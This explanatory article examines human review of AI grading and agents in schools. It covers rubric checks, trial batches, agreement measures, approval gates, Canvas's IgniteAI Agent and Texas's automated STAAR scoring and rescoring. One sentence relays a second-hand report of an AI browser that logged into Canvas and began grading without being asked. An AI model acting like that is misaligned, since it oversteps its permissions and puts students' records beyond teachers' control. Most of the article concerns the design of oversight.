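# Human review of AI agents that affect students' learning and records

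## What is human-in-the-loop review, and what do AI systems now do to students' grades and records?

In human-in-the-loop review, a person must examine what an AI system produces, and can change or reject it, before it takes effect. In education, the output may be a grade, a comment on an essay, a tutoring message or a change to a student's record. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can draft all of these. An AI agent, like the one the course platform Canvas now offers, can also take steps in other software, such as changing a deadline or entering a grade.

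AI grading needs review because these systems make mistakes, and a mistake in a grade can affect a student for years. But most teachers who use AI for marking do so to save time, and careful checking takes up some of the time saved. Much of the debate over review is about where checking helps most.

### One essay, from submission to transcript

Suppose a student hands in a history essay worth 20% of her course mark. Her teacher grades it against a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. The teacher may have written the rubric alone or started from a language model's draft, and software may then rework it. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) proposes a workflow in which the program first splits the instructor's rubric into smaller criteria and caps the points for each. A mistake at this stage affects the grading of every essay in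 the class.

The model then reads the essay, proposes a score and writes a comment explaining it. Either the score or the comment can be wrong on its own. For example, a fair score can come with a comment about an argument the student never made.

Next, a teacher usually enters the score in the gradebook, though an agent with access could do so too. It is now the score of record, which the institution stores and uses for later decisions without returning to the essay. Gradebook software needs no AI to multiply the score by its weight and add it to the others. The course mark goes onto the transcript, and some months later a counsellor or a program reads the transcript to decide whether the student gets a place in an advanced class.

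Say the model misread one criterion and took 10 points out of 100 off an essay. The essay counts for 20% of the course mark, so the error lowers that mark from 81 to 79. If the school gives a B from 80 upwards, the student now has a C and doesn't meet a placement rule that requires a B. Her teacher might have found the mistake in a few minutes by checking the essay against the rubric, but the counsellor sees only the C.

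### What "a human is involved" can mean

A school could truthfully say that a human is involved in grading this essay under at least four arrangements. The teacher may have written the rubric and never looked at a score. She may approve or change each proposed score before the student sees it. The system may release scores on its own while she watches a dashboard and has the power to stop it, which is supervision by monitoring. Or nobody may check the score until the student appeals. Appeals, complaints, rescores and audits are forms of after-the-fact correction, the repair of an output that has already taken effect.

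Only approval before release is human-in-the-loop review as defined above. The other kinds of review can still be useful, but they change who has to notice an error, or how. A teacher who approves scores sees each one before it is released. A teacher who monitors them has to spot a bad score among many good ones, and under an appeals process the student has to spot it.

On Singapore's national learning platform, teachers can monitor the Learning Assistant, a chat agent that guides students through a problem with repeated questions. The OECD's *Teaching for today's world* describes how teachers can limit the number of exchanges a student has and read the conversation logs. They do not approve each message, which would probably be impractical in a live conversation.

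Approval also covers a wide range of practices. *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?*, a University of Kent blog post about AI in university administration, describes a system that reads a student's request for support, assigns it a category and a priority, drafts a reply and suggests which service should handle it. A member of staff then sees a summary and can approve, edit or refer. By then the system has already determined what counts as relevant, and with dozens of cases waiting, approval is the fastest way through the queue, even though a workflow diagram would show a human decision. The post's test is whether the reviewer can recognise an error and has a clear way to correct it, which is more useful to ask a school than whether it has a human in the loop.

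Jisc, which supports British colleges and universities in their use of technology, met the same problem in a year-long pilot of AI marking that it launched in 2025. The pilot required human oversight but didn't specify its form. Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* reports several forms, all of which would pass as a human in the loop. In dual marking, as the pilot calls it, the educator reads the work and makes notes before seeing the AI's feedback, then gives the system those notes for a second draft. Graide, one of the tools in the pilot, uses no language model. It matches features of a student's work to comments that the same educator has made on similar work, so she is checking the tool against her own earlier judgements. In the least thorough form, an educator could skim the essay and the feedback and click "next".

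### Outputs that teach and outputs that go on file

Some AI outputs, such as feedback, hints and practice questions, affect what a student learns. Others, such as scores, misconduct flags, attendance entries and transcripts, affect the institution's records about the student. Teachers make a related distinction between formative assessment, which guides further learning, and summative assessment, which judges what a student has achieved. The same machine score can be formative on a first draft, where the student uses it to revise, and summative on the final version, where it counts toward the grade.

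A wrong score stays on record, so someone can find and correct it later, but people make other decisions based on it in the meantime. A wrong hint usually leaves no record, and the student has nowhere to appeal it. She may ignore it, or she may carry a misconception into the exam. A school therefore cannot treat feedback as harmless, even though a single piece of feedback matters less than a single score.

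*How AI Could Help or Hurt Student Testing* (Peetz Stephens, 2026) quotes Victor Lee, an education researcher at Stanford, who points out that a teacher's comment also signals to a student that somebody paid attention to her work. If no teacher has read the essay, that signal is false, however good the advice is.

Official guidance in England says teachers should use AI only for "low-stakes" marking and always check its results, according to the BBC's *Teachers can use AI to save time on marking, new guidance says*. Many AI outputs are hard to classify by their stakes, though. For example, another tool on the Singapore platform infers from a student's answers which concepts she has mastered and recommends what she should study next. That inference isn't a grade, but it is a stored judgement about her that influences what she studies afterwards.

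### How to tell whether a score is wrong

The simplest measure of a machine's scoring is exact agreement, the share of answers on which the machine's score equals the human's. It ignores how far apart the scores are when they differ, and it can be high by chance when most students get the same score.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a common measure in essay scoring, deals with both problems:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

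Here *O* with the subscripts *i* and *j* is the number of essays to which the human gave score *i* and the machine gave score *j*. *E* is the number expected if the two scores were independent. It equals the human's count of score *i* multiplied by the machine's count of score *j*, divided by the total number of essays. Because the gap between the scores is squared, a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

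Take ten essays on a scale from 1 to 4, and two machines.

| | Scores for essays 1 to 10 | Exact agreement | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | | |
| Machine A | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 80% | 0.90 |
| Machine B | 4, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 1 | 80% | 0.14 |

Each machine differs from the teacher on two essays. Machine A is off by one point each time, so its squared gaps add up to 2. Machine B is off by three points each time, giving the weakest work top marks and strong work the lowest, so its squared gaps add up to 18. The sum expected by chance is 21 for both, because both give the same mix of scores as the teacher. QWK is therefore 1 − 2/21, or about 0.90, for A and 1 − 18/21, or about 0.14, for B. QWK also corrects for agreement by luck. If a teacher gives seven essays out of ten a 3, a machine that gives every essay a 3 without reading any reaches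 70% exact agreement, but its QWK is 0.

A model's scores can move closer to human scores on average while tracking the differences between students less well, so neither measure settles which model to use. Sapkota and Murshed had six language-model configurations grade a seven-question undergraduate mathematics exam, mostly on 28 students' papers, once with a strict prompt and once with a prompt that differed only in giving partial credit more generously. With the strict prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended's totals differed from the human totals by 12.66 points on average. The generous prompt cut that difference to 8.00 points, but the correlation with the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34. Both correlations are fairly uncertain because they come from only 28 students.

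All of these numbers are calculated, for convenience, as if the human score were correct. But graders get tired, rush and disagree on borderline answers. Sapkota and Murshed note that scores vary even after instructors have written detailed rubrics and trained their assistants on sample answers. An 8-point gap between a machine's total and one grader's is alarming if a second grader would be within 2 points of the first, but unremarkable if the two graders would also differ by 8.

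A few errors are clear without a benchmark, such as a score recorded in the wrong student's file. Otherwise, a score can only be called wrong by comparison with another score, which could be the class teacher's, a second teacher's given without seeing the first, an average of several, or one a panel agrees on after discussion. If the class teacher gives an essay a 3, and a second teacher and the machine each give it a 4, the machine's score is wrong when compared with the class teacher's but not when compared with the second teacher's.

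### How much of this happens now

Teachers use AI heavily for preparation and much less for marking. Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 US teachers in April 2025, found that 60% had used an AI tool for work that school year. Only 16% used one at least monthly to grade or give feedback, and three quarters never did. American Institutes for Research's *Teaching With AI* (2026), which covers a single district, similarly found that 94% of educators used AI in some capacity but that grading and feedback were among the less common uses.

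Surveys suggest that probably fewer than one in ten teachers in England use AI for marking itself, though the figure is higher if feedback is included. In the National Education Union's *State of education* survey of February 2026, 76% of teacher members used AI for work and 7% used it for marking. Among secondary teachers, 10% used it for marking, up from 6% a year earlier. The Department for Education's *School and college voice* survey of December 2025 has a higher figure, 34% of secondary teachers who had used generative AI, but this is for a combined option covering marking, assessments, feedback and plagiarism checks, and it excludes teachers who had never used the tools. In a YouGov poll of UK teachers in June 2026, reported in Kenney's *AI use ‘cuts teacher workload but not hours worked’, study suggests*, 8% of AI users said they used it for marking or grading alone. In the OECD's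 international survey, which has 2024 data and a broader definition of AI, about a third of teachers used AI and 26% of those used it to assess or grade, or roughly 9% of all teachers.

In the YouGov poll, 39% of AI users wrote pupils' reports to parents with it, nearly five times the share who used it for marking. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* gives the same figure for English teachers in late 2025, and 55% in primary schools. A school report is a written judgement of a child, so teachers' caution about using AI for marking does not extend to every official judgement they make.

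The evidence on universities is thinner. Elon University's *How college faculty assess the present and future of higher education* (2026), a survey of 1,057 US faculty in autumn 2025, lists the eight most common uses of generative AI, and grading is not among them. The announcement of the results, *Elon/AAC&U national survey* (2026), describes the survey as non-scientific. At the University of British Columbia, 18% of the faculty who used generative AI for teaching used it to write or draft feedback to students. Anthropic found that educators who grade with its chatbot, Claude, often leave significant parts of the work to it, Connecticut Public (2025) reported, although the 22 faculty members in a companion survey rated grading as the task it did least well. It is unclear whether any of those assessments counted towards a student's grade.

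All of these figures share that uncertainty. They count people who use a tool, and they don't show how many machine scores reach a gradebook unread or how often an agent makes the entry. They also omit scoring that an institution runs itself, as Texas does for written answers on its state tests. In *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, Malek Ash and Senseman report a Gallup survey of 2,069 US public school teachers from February and March 2026, in which 58% had no guidance, formal or informal, on using AI for grading and feedback. Among those who had some, 54% said it neither encouraged nor discouraged the practice, which leaves each teacher to decide what to check before a student sees the AI's grades or feedback.

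## At which points should a person review?

A person can review AI grading at five points: while setting up the rubric, on a trial batch of essays, on each draft before the student sees it, on each change to the record, and on a sample of finished work. Review at one point can miss errors that are obvious at another. A teacher reading one essay at a time may not notice that the model marks the whole class too harshly, and a well-written rubric doesn't stop the model from misreading a paragraph.

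### The rubric and settings

An hour spent reviewing the rubric can prevent the same grading error from being repeated on every essay. The reviewer looks for criteria that two readers could interpret differently, unexplained specialist terms, points that don't add up to the total, and wrong settings, such as an incorrect maximum score. She can't tell from the rubric how the model will apply it to a particular essay.

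People can easily miss gaps in a rubric they wrote because they know what they meant. *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2025) describes GradeHITL, a system in which a language model generates questions about the rubric for a human expert. The model grades answers that experts have already scored and generates questions about, for example, what a term means or how fully an answer must cover a concept to earn the points. The expert receives the questions that came from the model's least confident grades. GradeHITL then tests whether each reply leads the model to the correct score on answers with known scores, and discards the replies that don't. Finally, the model uses the remaining replies to review its grading mistakes and add explanatory rules to the rubric, leaving the experts' own criteria unchanged.

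Li and colleagues tested GradeHITL on six questions, using 1,376 written answers from a national study of what teachers know about teaching mathematics. All the language-model tests used OpenAI's GPT-4o. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o matched the experts' score on 62% of answers, averaged over the six questions. An earlier system that refines the rubric automatically, using the model's mistakes on scored answers, reached about 80%, and GradeHITL reached 82%.

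The expert's replies added little, and even that gain is uncertain. Each question had only about 46 test answers, so two percentage points is roughly one answer. QWK improved on four of the six questions, stayed the same on one and fell slightly on one. A language model also answered some of the questions in place of the expert, so the result doesn't show how much the person contributed. Most of the improvement came from comparing the model's scores with human ones and refining the rubric where they differed, which a teacher can do herself with a small set of essays.

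### A trial batch

In a trial batch, the teacher and the software score the same essays separately, and the teacher compares the results before any student's grade depends on the software. This comparison can show that the software isn't following the rubric, even when the rubric is correct.

*Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-week classroom pilot at the University of Washington. Nineteen teachers tried Colleague AI's grading tool in 33 classrooms, where students submitted 936 pieces of work. Of the 13 teachers who returned a survey, over 60% could use the rubrics the AI drafted, mostly after minor changes. But a marine biology teacher who had set an assessment at 10 points found that the tool scored some students out of 10 and others out of 20. An engineering teacher reported that the tool took points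 off for things that weren't in the rubric. The teachers could not have found either fault by rereading the rubric and settings.

Reviewing a small batch reveals common faults far more reliably than rare ones. If a fault affects a share *q* of essays at random, the chance that a batch of *n* essays contains at least one example is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With 20 essays, that chance is about 99% for a fault that affects 20% of essays, but only 46% for one that affects 3%. The teacher must also recognise the fault to catch it.

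Universities have run trials of this kind on a larger scale. Queen Mary University of London's *EduMark AI* describes a "shadow marking" exercise in which educators and the AI assessed the same anonymised work. *AI in University Assessment*, from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, reports that AI marks fell in the right degree band, such as a first or an upper second, in only 35% to 63% of cases, depending on the university. A department that got such a result in a trial could reject the tool for marking before the tool put any student in the wrong band.

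A good trial result can become outdated. If the vendor changes the underlying model, or the teacher moves from history essays to lab reports, the old comparison is weak evidence about the new scores.

### Each draft before release

Reviewing every draft can catch mistakes that affect a single student, such as a misread criterion or a score that doesn't match its comment. In the Washington pilot, students asked their English teacher whether their grades were accurate, because the feedback was so positive and the scores were low. A teacher who read both before release could have changed one of them.

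Draft review is poor at catching errors that affect the whole class. If the model takes three points too many off every essay, each score looks plausible on its own.

Reviewing drafts also takes time, which became a problem in Jisc's marking pilot involving 38 UK colleges and universities. Ten of the universities are using Graide, and Times Higher Education's *AI marking trial ‘not looking to replace humans’* (2026) reports that academics there confirm its marks and feedback before students get them. Jisc first attributed cursory checking to a lack of diligence, but later to the pilot's own aim of reducing workload.

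Jisc's suggested solution is dual marking. To save time, the educator first notes only how well the work succeeds overall and what stands out, while the AI assesses it against the marking criteria and writes the detailed feedback. The educator must still read the essay. Tom Moule, who leads this work at Jisc, said in Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* that the benefit may be richer feedback rather than time savings. If he is right, a school that expects both careful review and large time savings will probably get only one.

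Jisc's findings come from community sessions, feedback forms and conversations with participants. They explain why people skim, but experiments are needed to measure how many errors reviewers miss when they do.

### Each write to the record

An agent can make mistakes when entering a correct, approved score in the gradebook. It might enter the score for the wrong student or assignment, record 9 out of 10 as 9 out of 100, or overwrite a score that the teacher corrected the day before. To find these errors, the reviewer compares the proposed entry with the approved draft and the existing record.

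Software can do much of this comparison. It can reject a score above the maximum and stop any entry that differs from the approved one. But at this stage, neither software nor a person can tell from the numbers alone whether an essay given a 7 deserved it.

### A sample afterwards

A random audit can find problems that began after the trial batch, errors that reviewers approved, and errors in outputs that nobody reviewed. It works best if the auditor scores each essay before seeing the recorded score, so that it doesn't influence her.

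An audit comes too late to prevent harm to the students whose work it covers, and a small audit can miss many errors. If a teacher audits 60 essays and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. If she does find an error, she can correct that essay's score, but other students affected by the same error keep their wrong scores unless she checks the rest.

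### Deciding where review is worth the time

A school can't carefully check every output at all five points. Where it should check depends partly on how much harm an error would do and partly on whether anyone can reverse the error. A teacher can restore an old score in seconds, but she can't take back a message telling a student he failed once he has read it.

The timing of review also affects how quickly students get feedback. One English teacher in the Washington pilot usually took two to three weeks to grade students' writing, and her students loved the prospect of getting a grade and feedback quickly. Holding every comment until she had read it would have removed most of that advantage. The platform let teachers show students the AI's feedback straight away so that students could revise and resubmit. The teachers then reviewed the work and returned their own feedback and grades. This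 arrangement suits feedback on a draft much better than a final grade, because a late comment on a draft may be useless and the student can still improve the work.

The total review time depends on how many items a person must check. A three-minute check is trivial for one essay but takes six hours for 120. The reviewer also needs the information that would expose an error. A head of department who sees only a column of scores can't tell whether the model misread an essay, so reviewing them is mostly a waste of her time, however important the grades are.

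A simple formula combines most of these considerations. Let *p* be the chance that an output contains an error. If nobody reviews it before release, there is a chance *a* that someone corrects the error later. In that case the harm and cost come to *h*, which includes the work of correcting it and whatever happened in the meantime. Otherwise the error stands and does harm *H*. The expected loss from leaving the output unreviewed is therefore

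$$p\,[(1-a)H + a\,h]$$

If a review catches an error with probability *d*, it prevents that share of the loss. So a review that costs *c* pays when

$$c < p\,d\,[(1-a)H + a\,h]$$

Suppose 3% of outputs contain an error, a review catches 70% of errors, and 10% of missed errors are corrected later. These numbers and the harms below are only illustrative. For a grade that affects a student's placement, let the harm of an error be *H* = 400 if it is never corrected and *h* = 100 if it is corrected later, where one unit is worth a minute of the teacher's time. The review is then worth up to 0.03 × 0.7 × (0.9 × 400 + 0.1 × 100), or about 7.8 minutes. For a practice hint with *H* = 5 and *h* = 1, it is worth up to about six seconds. A five-minute check therefore makes sense for the grade but not for the hint.

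The formula also shows why it makes sense to review the rubric first. If a rubric fault is as likely as the error above but affects 30 essays at once, finding it is worth 30 times as much review time, or nearly four hours. Early checks also reduce the value of later ones. If the rubric review and the trial batch cut the error rate from 3% to 1%, checking a placement grade is worth only about 2.6 minutes.

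The formula leaves out the errors that reviewers introduce. With the numbers above, review removes about 2.1 errors per 100 outputs, so a reviewer who wrongly changed more than about 2% of the correct scores would create more errors than she removed. The formula also treats every output as equally risky. A school that can identify the riskier ones, for instance with a confidence threshold, can calculate the value of review separately for each group. If holding back an output does some harm, *c* should include that harm as well as the reviewer's time.

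A bigger difficulty is that the teacher bears *c*, the minutes spent checking, while the student bears *H*, the lost place in the advanced class. Even a conscientious teacher, if she is busy and decides for herself how much to check, has a reason to check less than the formula implies. The school therefore has reason to set a minimum, at least for grades that affect later decisions.

### Approval gates for agents

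An approval gate is a technical block that stops an agent's action until an authorised person approves it. The simplest way to build one is to separate three permissions. Permission to read lets the agent see an essay or a score. Permission to propose also lets it prepare a new score and save it as a draft. Only permission to commit lets anyone change the score of record, and the school can reserve that permission for the teacher.

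In Buzz, a learning platform made by Agilix, AI produces "predictive grades" that teachers review, edit and release to students, according to the company's *AI in Buzz FAQ*.

Each approval should cover one exact change. If a teacher approves raising Maria's essay score from 71 to 81, the agent should be able to make only that change. If someone alters the score before the agent acts, the approval should lapse, because the teacher approved a change from 71 and the score is no longer 71.

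Batch actions are harder to review because one click can approve hundreds of changes. Suppose a teacher asks an agent to message everyone who scored under 70% on a quiz. The agent might include students who have a zero in the gradebook because they were absent. With only a confirmation box reading "Send 34 messages?", the teacher couldn't notice the mistake. She probably would notice it if she saw a list of names and scores with the zeros at the top. For large batches, the system could also apply the change to a few records first and wait for the teacher to check them.

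Undo makes mistakes easier to fix but doesn't remove the need for approval. To reverse a batch, the system must have stored every old value and a log of what the agent changed. It must also skip any record that someone has edited since, or it will erase a correct change along with the wrong ones. Undo works well for a score that no student has seen, but badly for a deadline extension, because students may already have planned their week around the later date.

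The record system, such as a gradebook, should block every change that lacks an approval, because a model can misinterpret or ignore an instruction to ask first. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, similarly recommends putting authorisation in the system that carries out the action, rather than relying on a language model to decide what is allowed.

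### What Canvas's agent may do to grades

Canvas's IgniteAI Agent can read grades, but Instructure, which makes Canvas, says the Agent won't change them. The Agent became available to instructors in March 2026. According to Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes* (2026), it carries out teachers' typed requests using more than 500 Canvas APIs, the channels through which programs send Canvas commands.

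Instructure's *What IgniteAI Agent Can't Do* lists modifying grades in the Gradebook among the things the Agent intentionally won't do, and adds that it won't grade student work. Two other Instructure descriptions are less clear. *What are the available AI features in Canvas* includes grades among the things the Agent helps users "manage", which could mean changing them. *Announcing IgniteAI Agent Availability for Admins* has the narrower phrase "track submissions and grades". Together, the three descriptions suggest that "manage" means finding and summarising grades. The Agent's product manager gives the example of asking how many As, Bs and Cs a course has.

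AI scoring in Canvas happens in a separate tool, Grading Assistance, which Instructure released in April 2026. It drafts rubric scores and feedback in SpeedGrader, the screen where teachers mark work. The teacher makes the final evaluation and has to commit any score the tool proposes. Ithaca College's *Canvas' IgniteAI Features and Nutrition Facts* says students get a notice if their instructor used it.

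Instructure's IgniteAI Agent can affect grades indirectly. It can manage deadline extensions, and in a course that deducts points for late work, a changed deadline can change a grade. It can also send messages to students. Instructure says users review and approve changes before students see them. In the company's *More Time Teaching, Less Time Tasking with IgniteAI Agent*, a biology teacher describes how the Agent paused and asked for confirmation before it changed her course. Instructure says this pause is deliberate. Constellation Research's *Instructure launches IgniteAI Agent for Canvas, builds on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) adds that instructors can preview the steps. These accounts don't establish how much detail a teacher sees before approving a large batch of changes.

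It is also unclear how large a batch can be. According to Instructure's list of limits as of April 2026, the Agent can't yet carry out multi-step operations across large sets of content or courses in one request. Yet in its announcement to instructors, the company advertises extending deadlines across multiple modules. ListEdTech's conference report, *InstructureCon 2026* (2026), says the Agent could restructure modules across 50 courses at once, or find every student who scored under 70% on a quiz and send them review materials. This is weaker evidence than a test, and Instructure paid the author's travel costs. Still, the Agent's abilities seem to be growing, so a college should test the current version before relying on a published limit. Ithaca College has kept the Agent from its instructors while it studies the tool.

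Instructure's promise about grades applies only to its own Agent. Other programs can reach the gradebook with an API token, a credential that gives software access to a user's Canvas account. The University of Missouri System's *Canvas user API token policy* warns that a token could let AI agents read and change any grades the user has access to. Canvas MCP's *A Model Context Protocol server for Canvas LMS integration* (2026) describes a third-party connector that links AI assistants to Canvas and has a bulk grading tool. The connector's documentation gives a limit of about 700 requests every ten minutes, which is fast enough to change a whole year group's scores before a teacher notices.

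A program can use a token to work in Canvas. The University of Missouri System gives tokens to individual staff only in rare cases and with approval, and holds them responsible for whatever a program does with one. But an AI browser doesn't need a token, because it can work through the teacher's ordinary login. The system's *AI Agents* relays a second-hand account of one such browser, Comet, that logged into Canvas and started grading and writing feedback without being asked. If Canvas required the teacher to confirm new scores on her phone before it saved them, neither a token nor an open browser session would be enough to change a grade.

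## How does review before release differ from correction afterwards?

When review happens before release, the institution decides which scores a person checks, and nobody has relied on those scores yet. Correction afterwards usually depends on somebody noticing a wrong score and asking for a change. By then the school may already have used the score to place the student in a class.

Texas uses both review before release and correction afterwards on a very large scale in its state tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), which include essays and short written answers. Since December 2023, a computer program has scored these answers first, and most of them receive the program's score. People score some of the answers before results are released. Afterwards, a district can ask for a person to rescore a test.

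The program, called the automated scoring engine, predicts the score a person would give an answer. It isn't a chatbot, and Cambium Assessment, a testing company, trains it on thousands of answers that people have already scored. The results matter to schools as well as students because they largely determine the A–F rating that Texas gives each school and district. If a school underperforms for several years, the state can replace the district's elected board.

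### Who scores what before release

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how this worked on that spring's reading and writing tests. The engine scored every answer. The system then sent three groups of answers to people:

- about a tenth of all answers, picked at random
- answers with something unusual about them, such as a very short essay to which the engine had given more than the minimum score
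- answers with low confidence, meaning that the engine's estimate of how likely its score was to match a person's fell in the lowest tenth

The people who scored these answers didn't see the engine's score, and their own became the score of record, so strictly speaking they replaced the engine's scores rather than reviewing them.

People scored 28.2% of the 9,690,388 answers. The random sample made up 9.6% of all answers, the unusual answers 2.3% and the low-confidence answers 16.4%. The low-confidence group was larger than a tenth because two versions of the engine scored each answer and either could flag it. The agency's report gives the share scored by the engine alone as 72.2% in one place and 71.8% in another. Added to the 28.2% scored by people, the first figure gives a total slightly over 100% and the second gives exactly 100%.

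There was a second version because the early human scores were also used to improve the engine. A few days after testing ended, Cambium retrained the engine on part of the random sample and ran it again on every answer. A human score given before release could therefore change the scores of students whose essays nobody read, whereas a rescore after release changes one student's result. In describing rescoring, the agency mentions no step that feeds the new score back into the engine.

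The rules gave some answers an automatic zero that no person checked. These were blank answers, refusals such as "I don't know", essays of eight words or fewer, essays with at least 80% of the text copied from the passage or the question, text repeated over and over, and longer answers written mainly in Spanish. They made up about 10% of all essays, or roughly 320,000, and nearly 16% of third-grade essays.

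Most of those zeros are probably right, since a student can hardly write an essay in eight words. But the random sample left these answers out as well, so it couldn't show how often the rules were wrong. If a third-grader's essay was mostly quotations, a person would read it only if her district asked for a rescore.

The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) had described this differently a few months earlier, stating that answers the engine marks as too short, repetitive or copied go to trained human scorers. Either the rule changed by the spring or the description was too simple. A district official who relied on it would have believed that a person had looked at every one of these zeros.

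### How often the engine and people agreed

The engine matched people's scores about as well as people matched each other's on the random sample, but it did clearly worse on the low-confidence answers. The table uses figures from the agency's spring 2024 report. The short-answer figures are averages over 16 questions. The essay figures are ranges over eight questions, each scored separately for ideas (0 to 6 points) and language conventions (0 to 4 points).

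| | Random sample | Low-confidence answers |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers: engine and person agree exactly | 87.1% | 72.5% |
| Short answers: two people agree exactly | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| Short answers: QWK, engine and person | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Short answers: QWK, two people | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Essays: engine and person agree exactly | 49–61% | 27–50% |
| Essays: engine and person two or more points apart | 7–13% | 9–30% |
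| Essays: QWK, engine and person | 0.81–0.92 | 0.38–0.76 |

The short-answer comparison gives the engine a slight advantage, because its scores are compared with final scores, in which an expert has already settled some disagreements, while the human figures compare two people's separate first scores. Even so, the engine agreed with the final score more often than two people agreed with each other on 15 of the 16 questions, so a general failure of the engine seems unlikely.

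The engine was less reliable on answers with low confidence values. People also disagreed more on these answers, which suggests that many of them are hard to score. On the tenth-grade essay, 30% of the engine's low-confidence scores for conventions differed from the human score by two or more points, on a scale with a maximum of 4. Sending those essays to people before release prevented many bad scores.

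No equivalent figure exists for two people scoring the essays, because a student's essay score is the sum of two readings. The essay figures still show how much a score can depend on who or what gives it. Removing the low-confidence essays from the average leaves those that only the engine scored. By rough arithmetic, a person would have given about four in ten of these a different ideas score, usually one point higher or lower. Because average human and engine scores were nearly the same, a second reading by a person would have raised the ideas score for around a fifth of these students and lowered it for another fifth, even if the engine was working as intended.

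### Rescoring on request

A parent who doubts a score has to ask the district to request a rescore. A person then rescores the answer. The district pays $50 for each test if the score doesn't change and nothing if it does. According to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), a rescore can raise a score but can't lower it.

Requests have grown very quickly. A Texas Tribune story carried by KSAT, a San Antonio television station, gives the state's figures for reading tests:

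| Spring | Rescore requests | Scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | not given |
| 2025 | 21,620 | nearly 6,200 by late July |
| 2026 | 64,489 | more than 13,300 |

The Longview News-Journal reported the figure for scores raised in 2025 while the agency was still reviewing requests. The state's 2024 count may not be comparable with districts' figures. Dallas alone says it asked for a review of more than 4,600 answers that year, more than the state's total, so the state and the district are probably counting different things.

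Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributed the growth to superintendents and the media making districts aware that they could ask. Rachel White, who studies education policy at the University of Texas at Austin, said it showed that educators who read their students' essays increasingly disagreed with the scores. Both explanations could be true, and asking also became easier. The Texas Education Agency (2025) announced that from spring 2026 districts could download written answers for a whole campus or district at once, so a school could look through hundreds of essays for promising cases.

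The agency defends its system by saying that scoring everything by hand would take four to five times as many scorers, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay results. It also points out that scores changed for under 0.5% of all open-ended answers on the 2026 reading tests.

That percentage is not an error rate, because most of the answers it covers never had a second reading. Scores went up on about 21% of the tests that districts sent in, but that isn't an error rate either, because districts choose tests they think deserve more points. The random sample is a much better guide to how accurate the scores are.

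### Does a higher score mean the machine was wrong?

When a person raises a score, the original mistake may have been a human scorer's rather than the engine's. People had given the original score in 42% of the cases corrected in 2026, and the engine in 58%. If people scored about 28% of answers that year, as they did in 2024, their scores were nearly twice as likely to be corrected as the engine's.

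That doesn't show that people are worse scorers, because they get the low-confidence answers, which are the ones on which two people disagree most. Districts also choose which essays to send in, and they may choose differently depending on whether a person or the engine scored them. The 42% does show that machine scoring alone doesn't account for the corrections.

Ordinary disagreement between readers could explain many of the successful requests. If a second reading would raise the ideas score on about a fifth of essays anyway, a district might get roughly a 21% success rate by picking essays at random. This comparison is rough because it applies 2024 agreement figures to 2026 requests and ignores the points for conventions and short answers. Still, the success rate alone is poor evidence that the engine is faulty.

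A Texas court reached a similar conclusion in July 2025, when it ruled against districts that had sued over the test. Some had pointed to the many zeros on essays and the high share of rescored tests that gained points. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that a rescore shows whether the engine and a human grader agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right. Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on its tests and was an expert witness for the state, attributed the falling scores to a real decline in achievement.

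The third-grade results from 2025 are harder to explain this way. Dallas sent in about 450 third-grade tests, and 85% came back with higher scores. In nearly 40% of cases, the score rose by at least four points on a ten-point scale. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted, compared with 28% for all grades. In the 2024 random sample, by contrast, the engine and human scorers differed by two or more points on only about 7% of third-grade essays for each of the two traits.

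Careful selection by districts could explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it. The scoring of that essay may well have gone wrong. These figures don't show whether the engine or people gave the original scores. The agency could check the scoring fairly cheaply by having people rescore a random sample of the third-grade essays without seeing the first score.

The superintendent of Alpine, a district of about 900 students in West Texas, complained to the agency after about 37% of the 79 tests she had sent in came back with higher scores. An official replied that such differences reflect the scoring scale and the inherent variability in evaluating writing. She accepted the point but said that the state does not allow for it in its ratings and treats every score as definitive. Her objection seems right. If a second reader would often give one point more or less, a single score is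 weak evidence about a student one point short of passing, whether a person or a machine gave it.

### Automatic rescoring near a cut-off

Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency has sent a student's essay for rescoring, without anyone having to request it, when the student's total on the reading test is within one point of the next performance level. A state law, House Bill 8, requires automatic rescoring by hand on certain reading tests only from the 2027–28 school year, but the agency started early, as it explained in *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*.

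The automatic rescore builds correction into the design. The district pays nothing, and nobody has to spot a suspicious score. The confidence threshold, a form of deferral, directs human effort to answers that the engine has probably scored wrongly, while the automatic rescore directs it to students for whom one point would change the result, even if the engine's confidence in the essay score was high.

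However, the rule can move students up a level but not down. Suppose a student needs 30 points to reach a level. If she has 29, a person rereads her essay and may raise her score to 30, but if she has exactly 30, nobody rereads it, even though a second reader might well have given her 29. The state should therefore expect the rule alone to raise pass rates a little, even if the first scores were right on average. It could defend this by arguing that wrongly failing a student does more harm than wrongly passing one.

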